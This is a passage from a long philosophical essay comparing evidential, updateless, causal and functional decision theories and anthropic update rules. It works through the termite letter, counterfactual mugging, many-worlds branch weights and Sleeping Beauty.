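An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter whenever it has no termites, which has a prior probability of 99%. It expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 to the predictor and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 to termites. An agent with a policy of refusing gets the letter only when it has termites, and it never pays.

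| | Expected loss after reading the letter | Expected loss by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The chance of termites is 1% whether the policy is to pay or to refuse. A policy of paying only changes which households receive the letter. Nearly everyone without termites gets it, instead of the few who have them. Paying is correlated with having no termites only among people who have the letter, just as the correlation in Fallenstein's example of the sleeper who wakes in 2100 held only among people who had the button.

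The conflict remains even if the predictor is imperfect. If the forecast is right 95% of the time, the expected loss after reading the letter is about $1,531 for paying and about $161,000 for refusing. Under the prior, however, refusing is still better, now by an expected $941.

You know who and where you are when you read the letter, so this is not a puzzle about self-locating belief. Minimal-class SSA rules out the worlds in which nobody gets the letter, which is enough to make an EDT agent pay. But if a vast number of your copies live in houses of their own and 1% of the houses have termites, some copies receive letters under either policy, so minimal-class SSA rules out nothing. An EDT agent that uses it and cares equally about all the copies compares a loss of $10,990 per copy if it pays with $10,000 if it refuses, so it refuses. *EDT with updating double counts* includes a general comment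 that minimal-class SSA makes an agent behave as if it were updateless in large and sufficiently random worlds but not in small ones.

### What UDT removes and what it keeps

A UDT agent donates its $10 instead of adopting "buy and copy", and it refuses to pay the predictor. A UDT Adam doesn't expect the deer to appear. In each case, the choice correlates with the good outcome only when the agent conditions on its own evidence, which UDT never does. The prior probability of a winning ticket, a sound house or a wounded deer is the same under every policy.

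In the smoking lesion, the correlation between smoking and the gene may already be present in the prior. UDT as defined so far conditions on the policy, so if people with the gene are more likely to adopt a policy of smoking, adopting it is still evidence of having the gene.

The example of the will shows how much each approach counts:

| How the agent evaluates pressing | What it counts | Gain from pressing |
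|---|---|---|
| EDT with SIA | cost, twin, bequest, duplicate | +$36 |
| EDT with minimal-class SSA | cost, twin, bequest | +$21 |
| UDT, conditioning on the policy | cost, twin, bequest | +$21 |
| UDT, using logical dependence | cost, twin | +$1 |
| UDT, using causal dependence | cost | −$2 |

Whether a UDT agent smokes depends on what the gene influences. If the gene affects the choice only by causing a craving, the craving is one of the observations to which a policy assigns an action. People with and without the gene are then equally likely to have the policy "smoke if you feel the craving", so having that policy is no evidence about the gene, and the agent smokes. If the gene also influences which policy people adopt, the policy is evidence about the gene. An EDT agent might still smoke after noticing its craving and updating on it, which is known as the tickle defence. A UDT agent that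 conditions on policies can't use this form of the defence because it doesn't update on what it notices, so it could abstain where an EDT agent would smoke.

Versions of UDT that don't evaluate policies by conditioning avoid this. In Fallenstein's simplified model, the probabilities of the worlds don't depend on the policy, so no policy is evidence about a settled fact. In Dai's original proposal, the agent considers what follows logically from its procedure returning a certain output. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, is similar. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain it, an agent holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on the output of its decision procedure and lets the rest vary. The gene and your grandmother's will don't depend on that output, but your twin's choice does, and so does a prediction made by running the same procedure. The agent therefore smokes in the lesion case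 and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If it used causal dependence instead, and chose after the prediction, it would take both boxes.

This way of sorting the cases seems right to many people, but it requires an account of what depends logically on what, which Dai left open. Conditional probabilities are much better understood, so the easiest version of UDT to define uses them, and it still treats an action as evidence about facts that are already settled.

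### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news irrationally, but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show it. Functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing, but not because one-boxing would be good news. They offer a new case in which an agent, John, can't influence anything he cares about through his choice except how much money he has.

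Kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will eventually release John unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. He forgets the first round before the second begins, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

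If John doesn't pay, he should give torture a probability of 90%, assuming that he updates on the red light in the ordinary way. If he does pay, the second light may be red only because he rigged the device, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Counting red lights gives the exact figures. Over 100 runs with tails and 100 with heads, these are the expected numbers:

| | Red lights on tails | Red lights on heads | Share of red lights that precede torture |
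|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| John pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

Paying adds nine red lights to each group, so seeing a red light becomes weaker evidence of torture. An EDT agent that updates by SIA pays if it would give up more than about $60 to avoid torture, even allowing for the cost of paying in both rounds. But the coin lands tails half the time whether John pays or not. Judged by the prior, a policy of paying costs an average of $1.09 per run and changes nothing else, so a UDT agent refuses. John also keeps his money under CDT and functional decision theory.

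Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the tickle defence doesn't help here. No hidden cause lies behind both John's choice and the coin, so he can't notice a feeling that would make his choice uninformative. His evidence comes from whether he actually pays. They add that the case undermines the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which favours EDT because people who follow it leave Newcomb's problem richer. Here the kidnappers torture people who pay as often as people who don't, and paying leaves them poorer.

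With minimal-class SSA, John doesn't pay. He rules out only the runs with two green lights. These are equally likely whether he pays or not, so the probability of torture is about 84% in both cases. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. John then never has the same experience twice, so the different update rules all put the probability of torture at 86.7% if he pays on any red light and 90% if he never does.

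This version still depends on how much John's choice tells him about his other choices. Suppose he sees a dim red light and takes his choice as evidence only about what he does on seeing a dim red light. Rigging the device after a dim light affects a bright one, so it doesn't change how often he sees dim red. Whatever he does now, the probability of torture is 90% if he expects never to pay on bright red and 86.7% if he expects always to pay on it, so in both cases he keeps his dollar. An evidentialist could therefore avoid paying by limiting the correlation to identical evidence. But by stipulation John makes the same choice on every red light, and it is hard to see why brightness would matter to him.

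Another evidential reply requires actions to be ratifiable, meaning that they still look best once the agent is sure it will take them. If John is sure that he pays, the probability of torture is 86.7% and he would save a dollar by not paying this once, so paying isn't ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this requirement would probably change the verdict, but object that the requirement sometimes rules out every action.

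Other evidentialists question the charge itself. The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks the comparison with an ostrich fits only theories that would have people manipulate their beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because someone deciding whether to take it can see that it wouldn't improve anything. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but reply that John's payment is a mistake whatever one calls it. On Finnveden's Shortform, a commenter sympathetic to EDT argued that it is reasonable to make the choice you would be glad to learn you had made, and that critics need to give a specific case where this goes wrong. John's case is a serious attempt to provide one.

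*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts the awkward verdicts. Someone who gets a letter from a perfect predictor and refuses to pay must have termites, so DiGiovanni considers paying defensible. An EDT agent that foresees the letter can also commit in advance not to pay. By the same reasoning, John could commit before the first light flashes to keeping his money, but this gives him no reason to keep it once he has seen red. Finnveden's lottery is harder to defend this way because its agent goes wrong while choosing a commitment. It hasn't yet seen the result of any draw, and it prefers the bad plan because it might already be one of the copies.

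Ignoring news can also be a mistake. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, which *Egan and Agents* discusses, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He thinks it very unlikely that he is one, yet he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. A CDT agent in his place uses its present low probability of being a psychopath and presses. An EDT agent takes account of what pressing would reveal and does not press. As in Coco's case, the news concerns a settled fact, but here that fact determines whether pressing the button would kill Paul, whereas Coco's chocolate is harmless whatever state he is in.

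## Choosing when every branch is real

While John waited in his cell to learn how the kidnappers' coin had landed, he didn't know which of two possible worlds was actual. If they had tossed a quantum coin, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, both results would have occurred, each in its own branch. He could have known this in advance and would have been uncertain only about which branch he was in. What an agent in this position should do depends on what branch weights mean for its choice, and on whether it cares about the branches it isn't in.

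### Branches and their weights

Suppose a coin toss splits the world into two branches that no longer affect each other, one with heads and one with tails. There is one of you before the toss, and afterwards each branch contains a person who remembers being you. According to *notes on can you control the past*, it is a mistake to ask before the toss which of these people you are. They share the same past, and nothing in it ties you to one rather than the other.

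The unsplit world has a weight of 1, and each toss divides a branch's weight among the new branches. A fair coin divides it equally, while a biased coin might divide it into 0.9 and 0.1, even though there are still two results. Physicists ordinarily follow the Born rule, which treats these weights as probabilities. But if every result occurs, it isn't obvious what the weights are probabilities of.

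If an agent ignores the weights and counts branches equally, the value of a bet can change because of an event that has nothing to do with it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, then tosses a second fair coin only if the first lands heads. There are now three branches, two with heads on the first coin (weight 1/4 each) and one with tails (weight 1/2). Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, describe a similar case with a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 if the first coin lands tails. Averaged equally over branches, the bet is worth (30 − 20)/2 = $5 after the first toss, but (30 − 20 − 20)/3, or about −$3.33, after the second. Averaged by weight, it is worth $5 after both tosses.

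Branches are also hard to count because decoherence, the process that separates them, has no sharp boundaries. In decoherence, traces of a result spread into the surroundings until the branches can no longer interfere with one another. Greaves (2003) points out in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that dividing the world slightly differently can greatly change the number of branches with a given result while hardly changing their total weight.

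### Caring about successors by weight

Greaves argues that if you know every result will occur, you have nothing to be uncertain about before the toss. You will have one successor who sees heads and another who sees tails, and you have the same reason to care about each as anyone has to care about their own future. In her view, how much you should care about each successor depends on the weight of their branch.

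In Greaves's example, you can sign a form before a quantum measurement. If you sign, one successor has to eat olives, which you value at −1, and the other gets chocolate, which you value at +1. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. If the chocolate branch has a weight of 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so you sign. You would do the same calculation for a gamble, although here both successors are certain to exist.

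The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have tried to prove that a rational agent must weigh its successors this way. Wallace gives a simple argument for two branches in *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper that he may no longer endorse. You choose whether to receive $1,000 on heads or on tails. Once the money is paid, a machine erases every trace of the coin and of your choice. Whichever you chose, there is now one successor with the money and one without it, and your choice makes no difference to the world from then on. If you care only about what happens after the erasure, you should be indifferent between the options, which means giving the two branches equal importance.

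Branches with unequal weights need a further step. Suppose a coin gives heads a weight of 1/3 and tails 2/3. One device measures the coin directly. Another adds some machinery, so that the same measurement produces three branches of equal weight, one with heads and two with tails. If branches of equal weight deserve equal concern, tails should get 2/3 of it when you use the second device. Deutsch and Wallace assume measurement neutrality, which means that a rational agent doesn't mind which device carries out the measurement. Under that assumption, tails should also get 2/3 with the first device.

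Someone who cares equally about every successor will reject measurement neutrality, because the devices produce different numbers of successors. Greaves rejects equal caring because there is no definite number of successors to count, but doesn't think this proves measurement neutrality. Greaves concludes that people who believe in branching may have to accept as a basic principle that they should care about successors in proportion to their branches' weights, much as most of us accept without proof that we should care about our own futures.

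On this account the weights belong in the utility function. If V(b) is how good things are in branch b, a branching world w is worth

U(w) = Σ weight(b) · V(b)

Before a toss, EDT and UDT can both use this formula and will agree. They can disagree once the agent has seen the result. Greaves's reason for caring about a branch is that it contains one's successors, and a person who has seen tails has no successors in the heads branch. An EDT agent that has seen tails may therefore stop caring about the heads branch, unless it has some other reason to care. A UDT agent follows the plan it would have chosen by the weights before the toss.

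### Uncertainty after the split

Sebens and Carroll place the uncertainty after the toss. While the coin is still under a cup, the world has already split, but neither of your successors knows which branch they are in. They can assign probabilities to being in each branch, and Sebens and Carroll argue that these must equal the branches' weights.

Their argument relies on the principle that changes elsewhere shouldn't affect your probabilities for the part of the world you are asking about. Suppose two screens display the result of a fair quantum toss. On heads, the first shows a heart and the second a club. On tails, the first shows a diamond and the second a spade. You haven't looked at either. If someone had wired the second screen the other way round, it would show the spade on heads and the club on tails. By the principle, this wouldn't change your probability that the first screen shows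 a heart or that the second shows a spade. With the new wiring, the heart and the spade are in the same branch, so they are equally probable. They must therefore be equally probable with the original wiring too, where they are in different branches, so each branch has probability one half.

Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal weights. They suggest that people should bet before a toss the way their successors will wish they had. They admit that this step needs a principle linking present choices to later wishes, and that the versions other philosophers have proposed imply that some agents who seem rational are not. The step also requires each successor to care only about their own branch.

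This account gives an EDT agent ordinary-looking probabilities to update. While the cup covers the coin, an agent that cares only about its own branch gives each branch a probability equal to its weight. When it sees tails, it gives heads a probability of zero. A UDT agent can't use these probabilities in the same way, because they don't exist before the toss. It can treat each branch as a possible history with a prior equal to its weight, or treat the whole branching world as certain and put the weights in its utility function, and both methods give the same sums.

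Adlam denies that rationality fixes such probabilities. If you don't know when you woke up, you can ask how probable each answer was, given the physical process that determined when you woke. But no process puts "you" into one branch and not another. After the split there is a person in each branch, and there are no further facts about who went where.

Adlam argues that when you bet, your probabilities for being each of several identical people only record whose winnings you want to increase. Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Five copies of you go into comas for a year. Each is assigned one of the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and fed in proportion to it, so they end up with very different masses. When they wake, before noticing their size, they bet on which number they have, and they must all make the same bet. If every copy's winnings count equally, they should bet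 on 1, because two of them will win. If winnings count in proportion to the winner's mass, they should bet on 10. No experiment could show which probabilities are right, because the choice of goal fixes them. If copy i's winnings have weight c_i, the copies will bet as if the probability of being copy i were c_i / Σ c_j.

For an EDT agent, this means its probability of being in a given branch is as much a matter of preference as how much it cares about that branch. UDT doesn't need those probabilities, but it still requires a weight for each branch, and Adlam's argument doesn't determine those weights.

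### Price's objection

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) objects to the attempt to prove that a rational agent must maximise a weighted sum over branches. A rule for ranking whole branching worlds expresses a preference about such worlds, and an agent could rationally have a different one, because rationality governs only how an agent acts on its preferences.

He asks us to imagine that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy, at a small risk to him, and he agrees. He then learns that they will copy his whole body and take the good leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is now much less willing, and hearing that the other ward is in a very low-weight branch wouldn't reassure him.

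Price thinks we normally disregard an improbable victim because we are confident that the victim won't exist. In a branching world the victim certainly exists, so a low weight doesn't justify disregarding them in the same way. The choice is more like dividing goods among several people, where adding up benefits is controversial. Many parents would rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than leave $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, although the second option gives no child less money. Similarly, a person might want to keep every successor above some minimum, however much the others could gain.

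Greaves replied in a panel discussion that all the successors are oneself, unlike the people in a problem of distributive justice. Price answers that decision theory takes account of what the agent cares about now, whether or not the people affected are the agent's future selves.

The objection weakens Deutsch and Wallace's position more than that of Greaves, who already doubts that their proof compels anyone. It doesn't show that caring about branches in proportion to their weight is unreasonable, and Price concedes that the alternatives he mentions are far from a complete policy. But if he is right, neither EDT nor UDT can determine how much an agent should care about each branch, and the verdicts below hold only for agents with the stated preferences.

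### The mugging with a quantum coin

In the counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. With an ordinary coin, an EDT agent that hears "tails" concludes that no one could have received the reward, so it refuses. With a quantum coin, the heads branch exists, and someone there has $10,000 or nothing, depending on Omega's prediction.

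Suppose the branches have equal weight and Omega predicts perfectly. An EDT agent that cares about every branch in proportion to its weight values paying at $4,950 and refusing at $0, so it pays. A UDT agent gets the same values from its prior. The EDT agent has updated on the result and knows it is in the tails branch, but its utility still includes the heads branch. An EDT agent that cares only about its own branch compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. In *SUDT*, Fallenstein makes a similar point about a universe that contains every possible experience. Someone who hears how the coin landed may be confident of being on that side, but a version of that person still exists on the other side.

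A UDT agent pays if its utility counts both branches. *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* makes this condition explicit. It describes two worlds, one where the agent decides and one where the predictor does, and stipulates that the agent cares about them equally. A UDT agent that valued only what happens on tails would refuse, as it would with an ordinary coin.

| Agent asked for $100 after tails | Ordinary coin | Quantum coin |
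|---|---|---|
| EDT, cares only about its own branch | refuses | refuses |
| EDT, cares about every branch by weight | refuses | pays |
| UDT, utility counts heads and tails | pays | pays |
| UDT, utility counts only tails | refuses | refuses |

Only the second agent treats the two coins differently, so its choice depends on physics, and it may be unsure which account of physics is true. If q is its probability, after seeing tails, that the heads branch exists, paying is worth q × 4,950 − (1 − q) × 100, which is positive when q is above about 0.02. An agent that cares about all branches should therefore pay even if it gives the many-worlds reading a probability of only one in fifty.

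Agents that weigh branches differently may accept different deals. If Omega asked for $4,000 that you needed for food, paying would still have a weighted value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $4,000 = $3,000, but you could refuse if you accept Price's minimum for every successor.

The LessWrong Wiki describes a symmetric variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result. Always paying leaves you with $9,900 in both branches, while never paying leaves you with nothing in either. Here even an EDT agent that cares only about its own branch can have a reason to pay. Let d be the probability that the agent would pay on the other result given that it pays on this one, minus that probability given that it refuses. Paying is then worth $(10,000d − 100) more than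 refusing, so the agent pays if d is above 0.01. If it considers its two responses independent, it refuses in both branches, and each of its successors gets nothing instead of $9,900. An agent that cares about both branches has a reason to pay even without the correlation, because each payment brings $10,000 to the other branch.

### What an action can still reveal

An action can be news about which world is actual only if the agent is unsure of that. If it already knows that there is one branching world w, and knows what it contains apart from the effects of the choice, then P(w) is 1 whichever action it takes. No probability moves between worlds, leaving

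EU(a) − EU(b) = U(w, a) − U(w, b)

The action may still reveal which branch the agent is in. But if the agent's utility is a total over all branches, that total is the same whichever branch it is in.

Finnveden's "buy and copy" lottery shows the difference this makes. The agent buys a $10 ticket that could win $100, and copies itself only if it wins. In a quantum version, the chances of winning and losing are replaced by branch weights of 0.01 and 0.99. If each observer counts in proportion to the weight of its branch, the agent's probability of being in the winning branch is 0.91, the same as its probability of winning under SIA.

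An EDT agent that cares only about the charity in its own branch values the plan at $91 and buys the ticket. An agent that cares about the charity in every branch values it at 0.01 × 100 = $1 and donates the $10. The second agent also believes that it is probably in the winning branch if it adopts the plan, but this doesn't raise the total across branches.

The same reasoning applies to the smoking lesion if a quantum event decided whether the agent would have the gene. Branches with and without the gene both exist with fixed weights, so for an agent that cares about all of them, choosing to smoke isn't evidence of more cancer overall. An action could still be evidence about how good the whole world is if it is correlated with a mathematical statement, which is true in every branch or in none, or with a fact settled before the branches separated, which may be the same in all of them.

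### When a large world makes an agent updateless

A commenter on the calculator bet claimed that minimal-class SSA makes an EDT agent updateless by default in a large and varied enough world. Every possible observation is made by someone in such a world, so the agent's evidence rules out nothing and its probabilities stay at their prior values. The agent then evaluates an action a as Σ P(w) · U(w, a), where P is the prior. An updateless agent would evaluate its response to that evidence in the same way.

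When a quantum coin toss branches the world, some observers see heads and others see tails. Suppose two theories give the heads branch weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and you consider them equally probable. You toss the coin once and see heads. Sebens and Carroll treat the weights as likelihoods and raise the probability of the first theory to 0.9. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a minimal reference class, it stays at 0.5, because both theories imply that somebody sees heads. Adlam similarly argues, on different grounds, that purely self-locating information should never change one's opinion about which world is actual.

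Now suppose that everyone who sees heads can accept a bet that wins $1 if the weight of heads is 0.9 and loses $L if it is 0.1. A policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × L, so it is good in advance if L is below 9. The limits for an EDT agent that has seen heads are:

| | Counts only its own branch | Counts every branch by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-class SSA | L < 1 | L < 9 |
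| Updates by the weights | L < 9 | L < 81 |

Branch weights can therefore produce the same double counting as numbers of copies. An agent that doesn't update gets the right limit, but only if it cares about every branch. If it cares only about its own branch, it bets at even odds even after seeing strong evidence, however many times it tosses the coin.

A varied world also changes what an EDT agent does in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time. If a quantum event causes its errors, both full and empty boxes exist under any policy. Consider an agent that sees the million, cares about every branch, and would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Its total across branches is $950,050 if it leaves the thousand and $51,000 if it takes it, so it leaves the thousand, as a UDT agent would. If the predictor's error is instead an unknown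 fact about a single small world, seeing the full box rules out every world in which the box is empty. The agent then takes both boxes, because it counts only the money in front of it.

The result in Conitzer's example of white, black and grey rooms also changes if quantum coins decide the colours. Waking in a white room no longer rules out "black, then grey", because all four sequences exist. If the agent cares about all of them and expects to make the same choice in white and black rooms, accepting is worth (−24 + 18 + 18 − 24)/4 = −3, so it refuses and avoids the guaranteed loss.

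But some facts are the same in every branch. If you prove a theorem, you exclude the worlds in which it is false, because nobody there has a valid proof of it. The double counting in Finnveden's example with two theorems can therefore persist in a universe of any size. A large world also doesn't help two copies who have different numbers and must choose different letters, because an EDT agent still considers its response to one number at a time, while a UDT agent compares whole policies. And if the EDT agent doubts that the world is large, its observations can exclude the small worlds it considered possible, so it begins to update again.

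This last problem can affect the evidence for branching itself. Suppose you initially give equal probability to many worlds and to a single world with a random coin. After you see tails, minimal-class SSA raises the probability of many worlds to 2/3, because someone was certain to see tails if there are many worlds, but the chance was only 50% if there is one. Seeing heads would have had the same effect. Sebens and Carroll note that a many-worlds theory becomes too easy to confirm if every result that some successor sees is given a likelihood of 1. Using the branch weights as likelihoods avoids this, because tails then has a likelihood of one half under both theories.

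### Sleeping Beauty and the second coin

An agent can have several copies because the world has split or because one branch contains several of them. Sebens and Carroll compare these two cases using two versions of Sleeping Beauty. The first is the usual experiment with a fair quantum coin, where the tails branch contains two awakenings. In the second, tails leads to another quantum toss that decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday, so each of the three branches contains one awakening.

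Sebens and Carroll give each observer the weight of the branch they are in, and divide by the total weight of all the observers with the same evidence:

P(observer i) = w_i / Σ w_j

In the first version, all three awakenings are in branches of weight 1/2, so each has a probability of 1/3. In the second, the heads awakening has a weight of 1/2 and each tails awakening has a weight of 1/4, so heads has a probability of 1/2. The probabilities differ because splitting a branch divides its weight among the people in it, while each copy made within a branch has the branch's full weight.

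Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can accept a bet that wins $30 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The table shows the bet's value to an EDT agent that makes the same choice at every awakening.

| | Two awakenings in one tails branch | One awakening in each of two tails branches |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Value if she counts every branch by weight | $5 | $10 |
| Value if she counts only her own branch | −$3.33 | $10 |

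The negative value comes from the evidential thirder's double counting. The three-branch version avoids this double counting because no branch contains two awakenings. If she counts every branch, she never needs the probability of heads, and both values match what she would have calculated on Sunday.

Zhang argues that heads should get one half in both versions. He agrees with the philosopher Peter Lewis that it makes no difference to Beauty's credence whether she wakes twice in one branch or once in each of two branches. In either case, if the coin lands tails, the Monday and Tuesday awakenings are both certain to occur, and Beauty should divide the probability of tails between them. Lewis preferred one third for the ordinary coin and presented the argument as a problem for the many-worlds interpretation.

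Zhang also answers a thirder argument by Na'ama Hallakoun, Berry Groisman and Lev Vaidman. They describe Monday and Tuesday separately, each as an equal combination of heads and tails, which gives four pairs of day and result with the same weight. Beauty is asleep in one of them, so on waking she removes it and gives each of the other three a probability of one third. Zhang objects that a weight gives the probability of a branch, not of an event within it. The coin caused only one split, so heads has probability one half, and rescaling the three remaining pairs normalises the weights a second time.

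Thirders can reply that Zhang's objection is circular. Sebens and Carroll agree that the Born rule gives the right probabilities for the result of a measurement, but think Beauty is also uncertain about which awakening this is. By their principle, what happens on Tuesday shouldn't affect how she compares heads on Monday with tails on Monday, so these must be equally probable. The two awakenings on tails must also be equally probable, because they are physically identical and in the same branch, so each of the three awakenings has a probability of one third. To keep heads at one half, Zhang has to give heads on Monday twice the probability of tails on Monday, although the two branches have the same weight and Beauty is in the same state in both.

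Zhang defends this ratio by objecting to Elga's version of the story, in which the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. In that version, if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she also learns that nobody has tossed the coin yet, which wouldn't be true if they had tossed it on Sunday. In a branching world this difference is real, because the world hasn't yet split when Beauty wakes on Monday. But Sebens and Carroll's rule still gives Tuesday a probability of 1/3, the same as when the toss comes first, because Monday's single awakening has a weight of 1 and Tuesday's has 1/2.

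If there is a right way to assign such probabilities, the thirder has the stronger argument here, because Zhang gives no independent reason for dividing a branch's weight among the awakenings inside it. Adlam would deny that there is a right way. For the ordinary coin, Adlam thinks this view supports double halfing, on which the probability of heads stays at one half both when Beauty wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. With a quantum coin, all three awakenings are in the same world, so on Adlam's view Beauty may divide her probability among them in any consistent way.

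## Whether to act on what you have learned

When Omega uses a quantum coin, an EDT agent that has seen tails pays if it cares about the heads branch and refuses if it doesn't. Christiano tentatively suspects that much of the dispute between EDT and UDT is also about whom an agent should care about once it has learned who it is. The two sides can disagree about this even when they agree on every calculation. He illustrates the view with a case that has no predictor.

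### Two buttons

Suppose somebody splits you into copies A and B and puts them in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each copy has a button. If A presses it, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses it, nothing happens. Neither copy knows yet which one it is.

Even a selfish EDT agent presses. It has a 1/2 chance of being A and losing $1, and a 1/2 chance of being B and gaining $2, because A will press if B does. Pressing has an expected value of 1/2 × (−$1) + 1/2 × $2 = $0.50.

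Now suppose each copy sees its letter. B's choice has no effect, so only A's matters. If A values a dollar for B at c times a dollar for itself, pressing is worth 2c − 1, so A presses if c is above one half. A UDT agent that valued both copies equally before the split still presses. An EDT agent that cares only about itself doesn't press, because it has learned that it is the one who pays.

Christiano thinks it is easy to see why you would want to make yourself updateless before the letters appear. Any two agents can gain by promising to value each other's welfare. A and B are in an unusually good position to do this because they start out identical, and it is obvious what a fair promise would be. If both copies already want to maximise total happiness, they press whatever letter they see without needing the promise.

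The case is harder if a coin decides which one of the copies exists, and B gets the $2 if A would have pressed. This is the counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes. A copy that sees "A" gives up a dollar by pressing, in the only world there is, for the sake of someone who isn't in it. Christiano agrees that pressing feels odd, but attributes this to a careless use of the word "exist". If B's money depends on A's decision, then B's world contains some version of A going through this same reasoning, apparently mistaken about whether it exists. That reply works better for a predictor that simulates A than for one that relies on a personality test.

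One of Christiano's readers asked whether you would help a recent copy of yourself that has had one experience you haven't, and whether you would help a version of yourself that, on the ordinary view, doesn't exist. The reader thought it reasonable to answer yes to both, and perhaps sensible for a selfish agent to answer no to both, but suspected that answering yes to only one reflects some confusion about existence or personal identity. That isn't clear, because someone can care about every copy that exists and give no weight to copies that don't. Many defenders of updating would say this is how caring about people normally works.

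Differences in values can't explain the whole dispute between these theories and CDT. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, each prisoner may want only a shorter sentence for herself, and under EDT and UDT she should still keep silent. Wei Dai accepts that values explain much of why people find UDT counterintuitive, but he denies that the disagreement is only about words. A UDT agent may value some of its copies more than others, but it can't change those valuations when it observes something, whereas human beings seem to change theirs all the time.

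### Commitments and beliefs

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* is the most developed defence of updating. DiGiovanni begins by noting that EDT compares only the actions an agent can take. Suppose Beauty hears on Sunday about Briggs's bets, which guarantee a loss for an evidential thirder who accepts them all. If she can bind herself, she takes the Sunday bet and commits to refusing the other, because she has nothing to update on yet and can see that accepting both loses money. When she wakes, she can consistently give heads a probability of one third and still refuse the second bet, because she is no longer able to accept it.

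If she had no way to bind herself, she wakes to an offer that looks favourable by her own probabilities, and she cannot change what she did on Sunday. A plan that included accepting the offer would have looked bad two days earlier, but DiGiovanni doesn't see that as a reason for her to turn it down.

The same reasoning applies to someone who first hears of the counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. They never had the viewpoint from which paying looked like a good deal, so it is hard to see why they should act on it. The world in which the coin landed heads had equal weight beforehand, but in DiGiovanni's words it "simply doesn't exist". The philosopher Brian Hedden defended a related view in 2015, "time-slice rationality", on which what is rational for you now depends on your present perspective and not on your earlier ones.

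A supporter of UDT can hold, as a basic principle, that decisions should be ex ante optimal, and DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute this. But the Dutch books then add no further support, because they show only that people who reject the principle sometimes violate it.

The other half of the defence concerns beliefs. Christiano treats beliefs as the odds at which an agent would bet, so an update rule that produces bad bets has nothing in its favour. DiGiovanni replies that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose at all. Even if your whole life consisted of one decision, with no bookmakers and no long run, you would presumably still want your opinions to be reasonable. Christiano allows considerations such as simplicity to favour one prior over another, and DiGiovanni asks why similar considerations shouldn't favour one update rule over another.

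Choosing an update rule by its betting results also makes beliefs depend on things that have no bearing on them. Under Briggs's pairing, evidential theorists should be halfers and causal theorists should be thirders. If a defence of CDT persuaded a woman in Beauty's position, she would have to lower her probability of heads from one half to one third, although she had learned nothing about the coin. She might have to change it again if she stopped caring about her other awakening. Hardly anyone is certain which decision theory is right, and DiGiovanni can't think of another subject in which people adjust their beliefs about the facts to fit their uncertainty about how to act.

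This is less of a problem for UDT than for a version of EDT that doesn't update, because a UDT agent's choices don't depend on its opinion about the coin. It can therefore hold whatever opinion it finds most reasonable.

One commenter compared the dispute to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either works, but someone who follows both adds red twice. Similarly, one can account for Beauty's two awakenings in her probabilities or in her payoffs, but doing both counts them twice. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is a view about what is likely to be true and EDT is a view about what to do, so they aren't two recipes for one thing, and neither was meant to produce the ex ante optimal policy. The comparison should therefore persuade only someone who already wants that policy.

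A reply on Finnveden's Shortform from April 2026 defends the high odds of the calculator bet more directly. Suppose you have no copies when you read the calculator, which is right 99% of the time. Somebody then makes N copies of you with probability 0.99 if the calculator was right and 0.01 if it was wrong, and all of you bet. The calculator is probably right, and if it is, there are probably many of you. These are separate reasons to bet heavily, so using both is not double counting.

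The numbers support this, but in the original bet UDT still accepts the same odds as EDT. Judged before the reading, a policy of accepting when the reading is "true" is worth about 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01N × L, which is positive for any L below 9,801. In Christiano's version, the prior contains only one factor of 99, and the second appears when the agent updates.

### Verdicts and reasons

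Much of the case against updating consists of examples where updating leads to choices that seem absurd. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that this is the wrong way to choose a theory. It resembles the reasoning of someone who plays a new dice game at a casino because it seems obvious that she should. She can't work out the odds, but she fits her beliefs to that verdict, concluding that the winning outcomes must be likely because otherwise playing wouldn't make sense.

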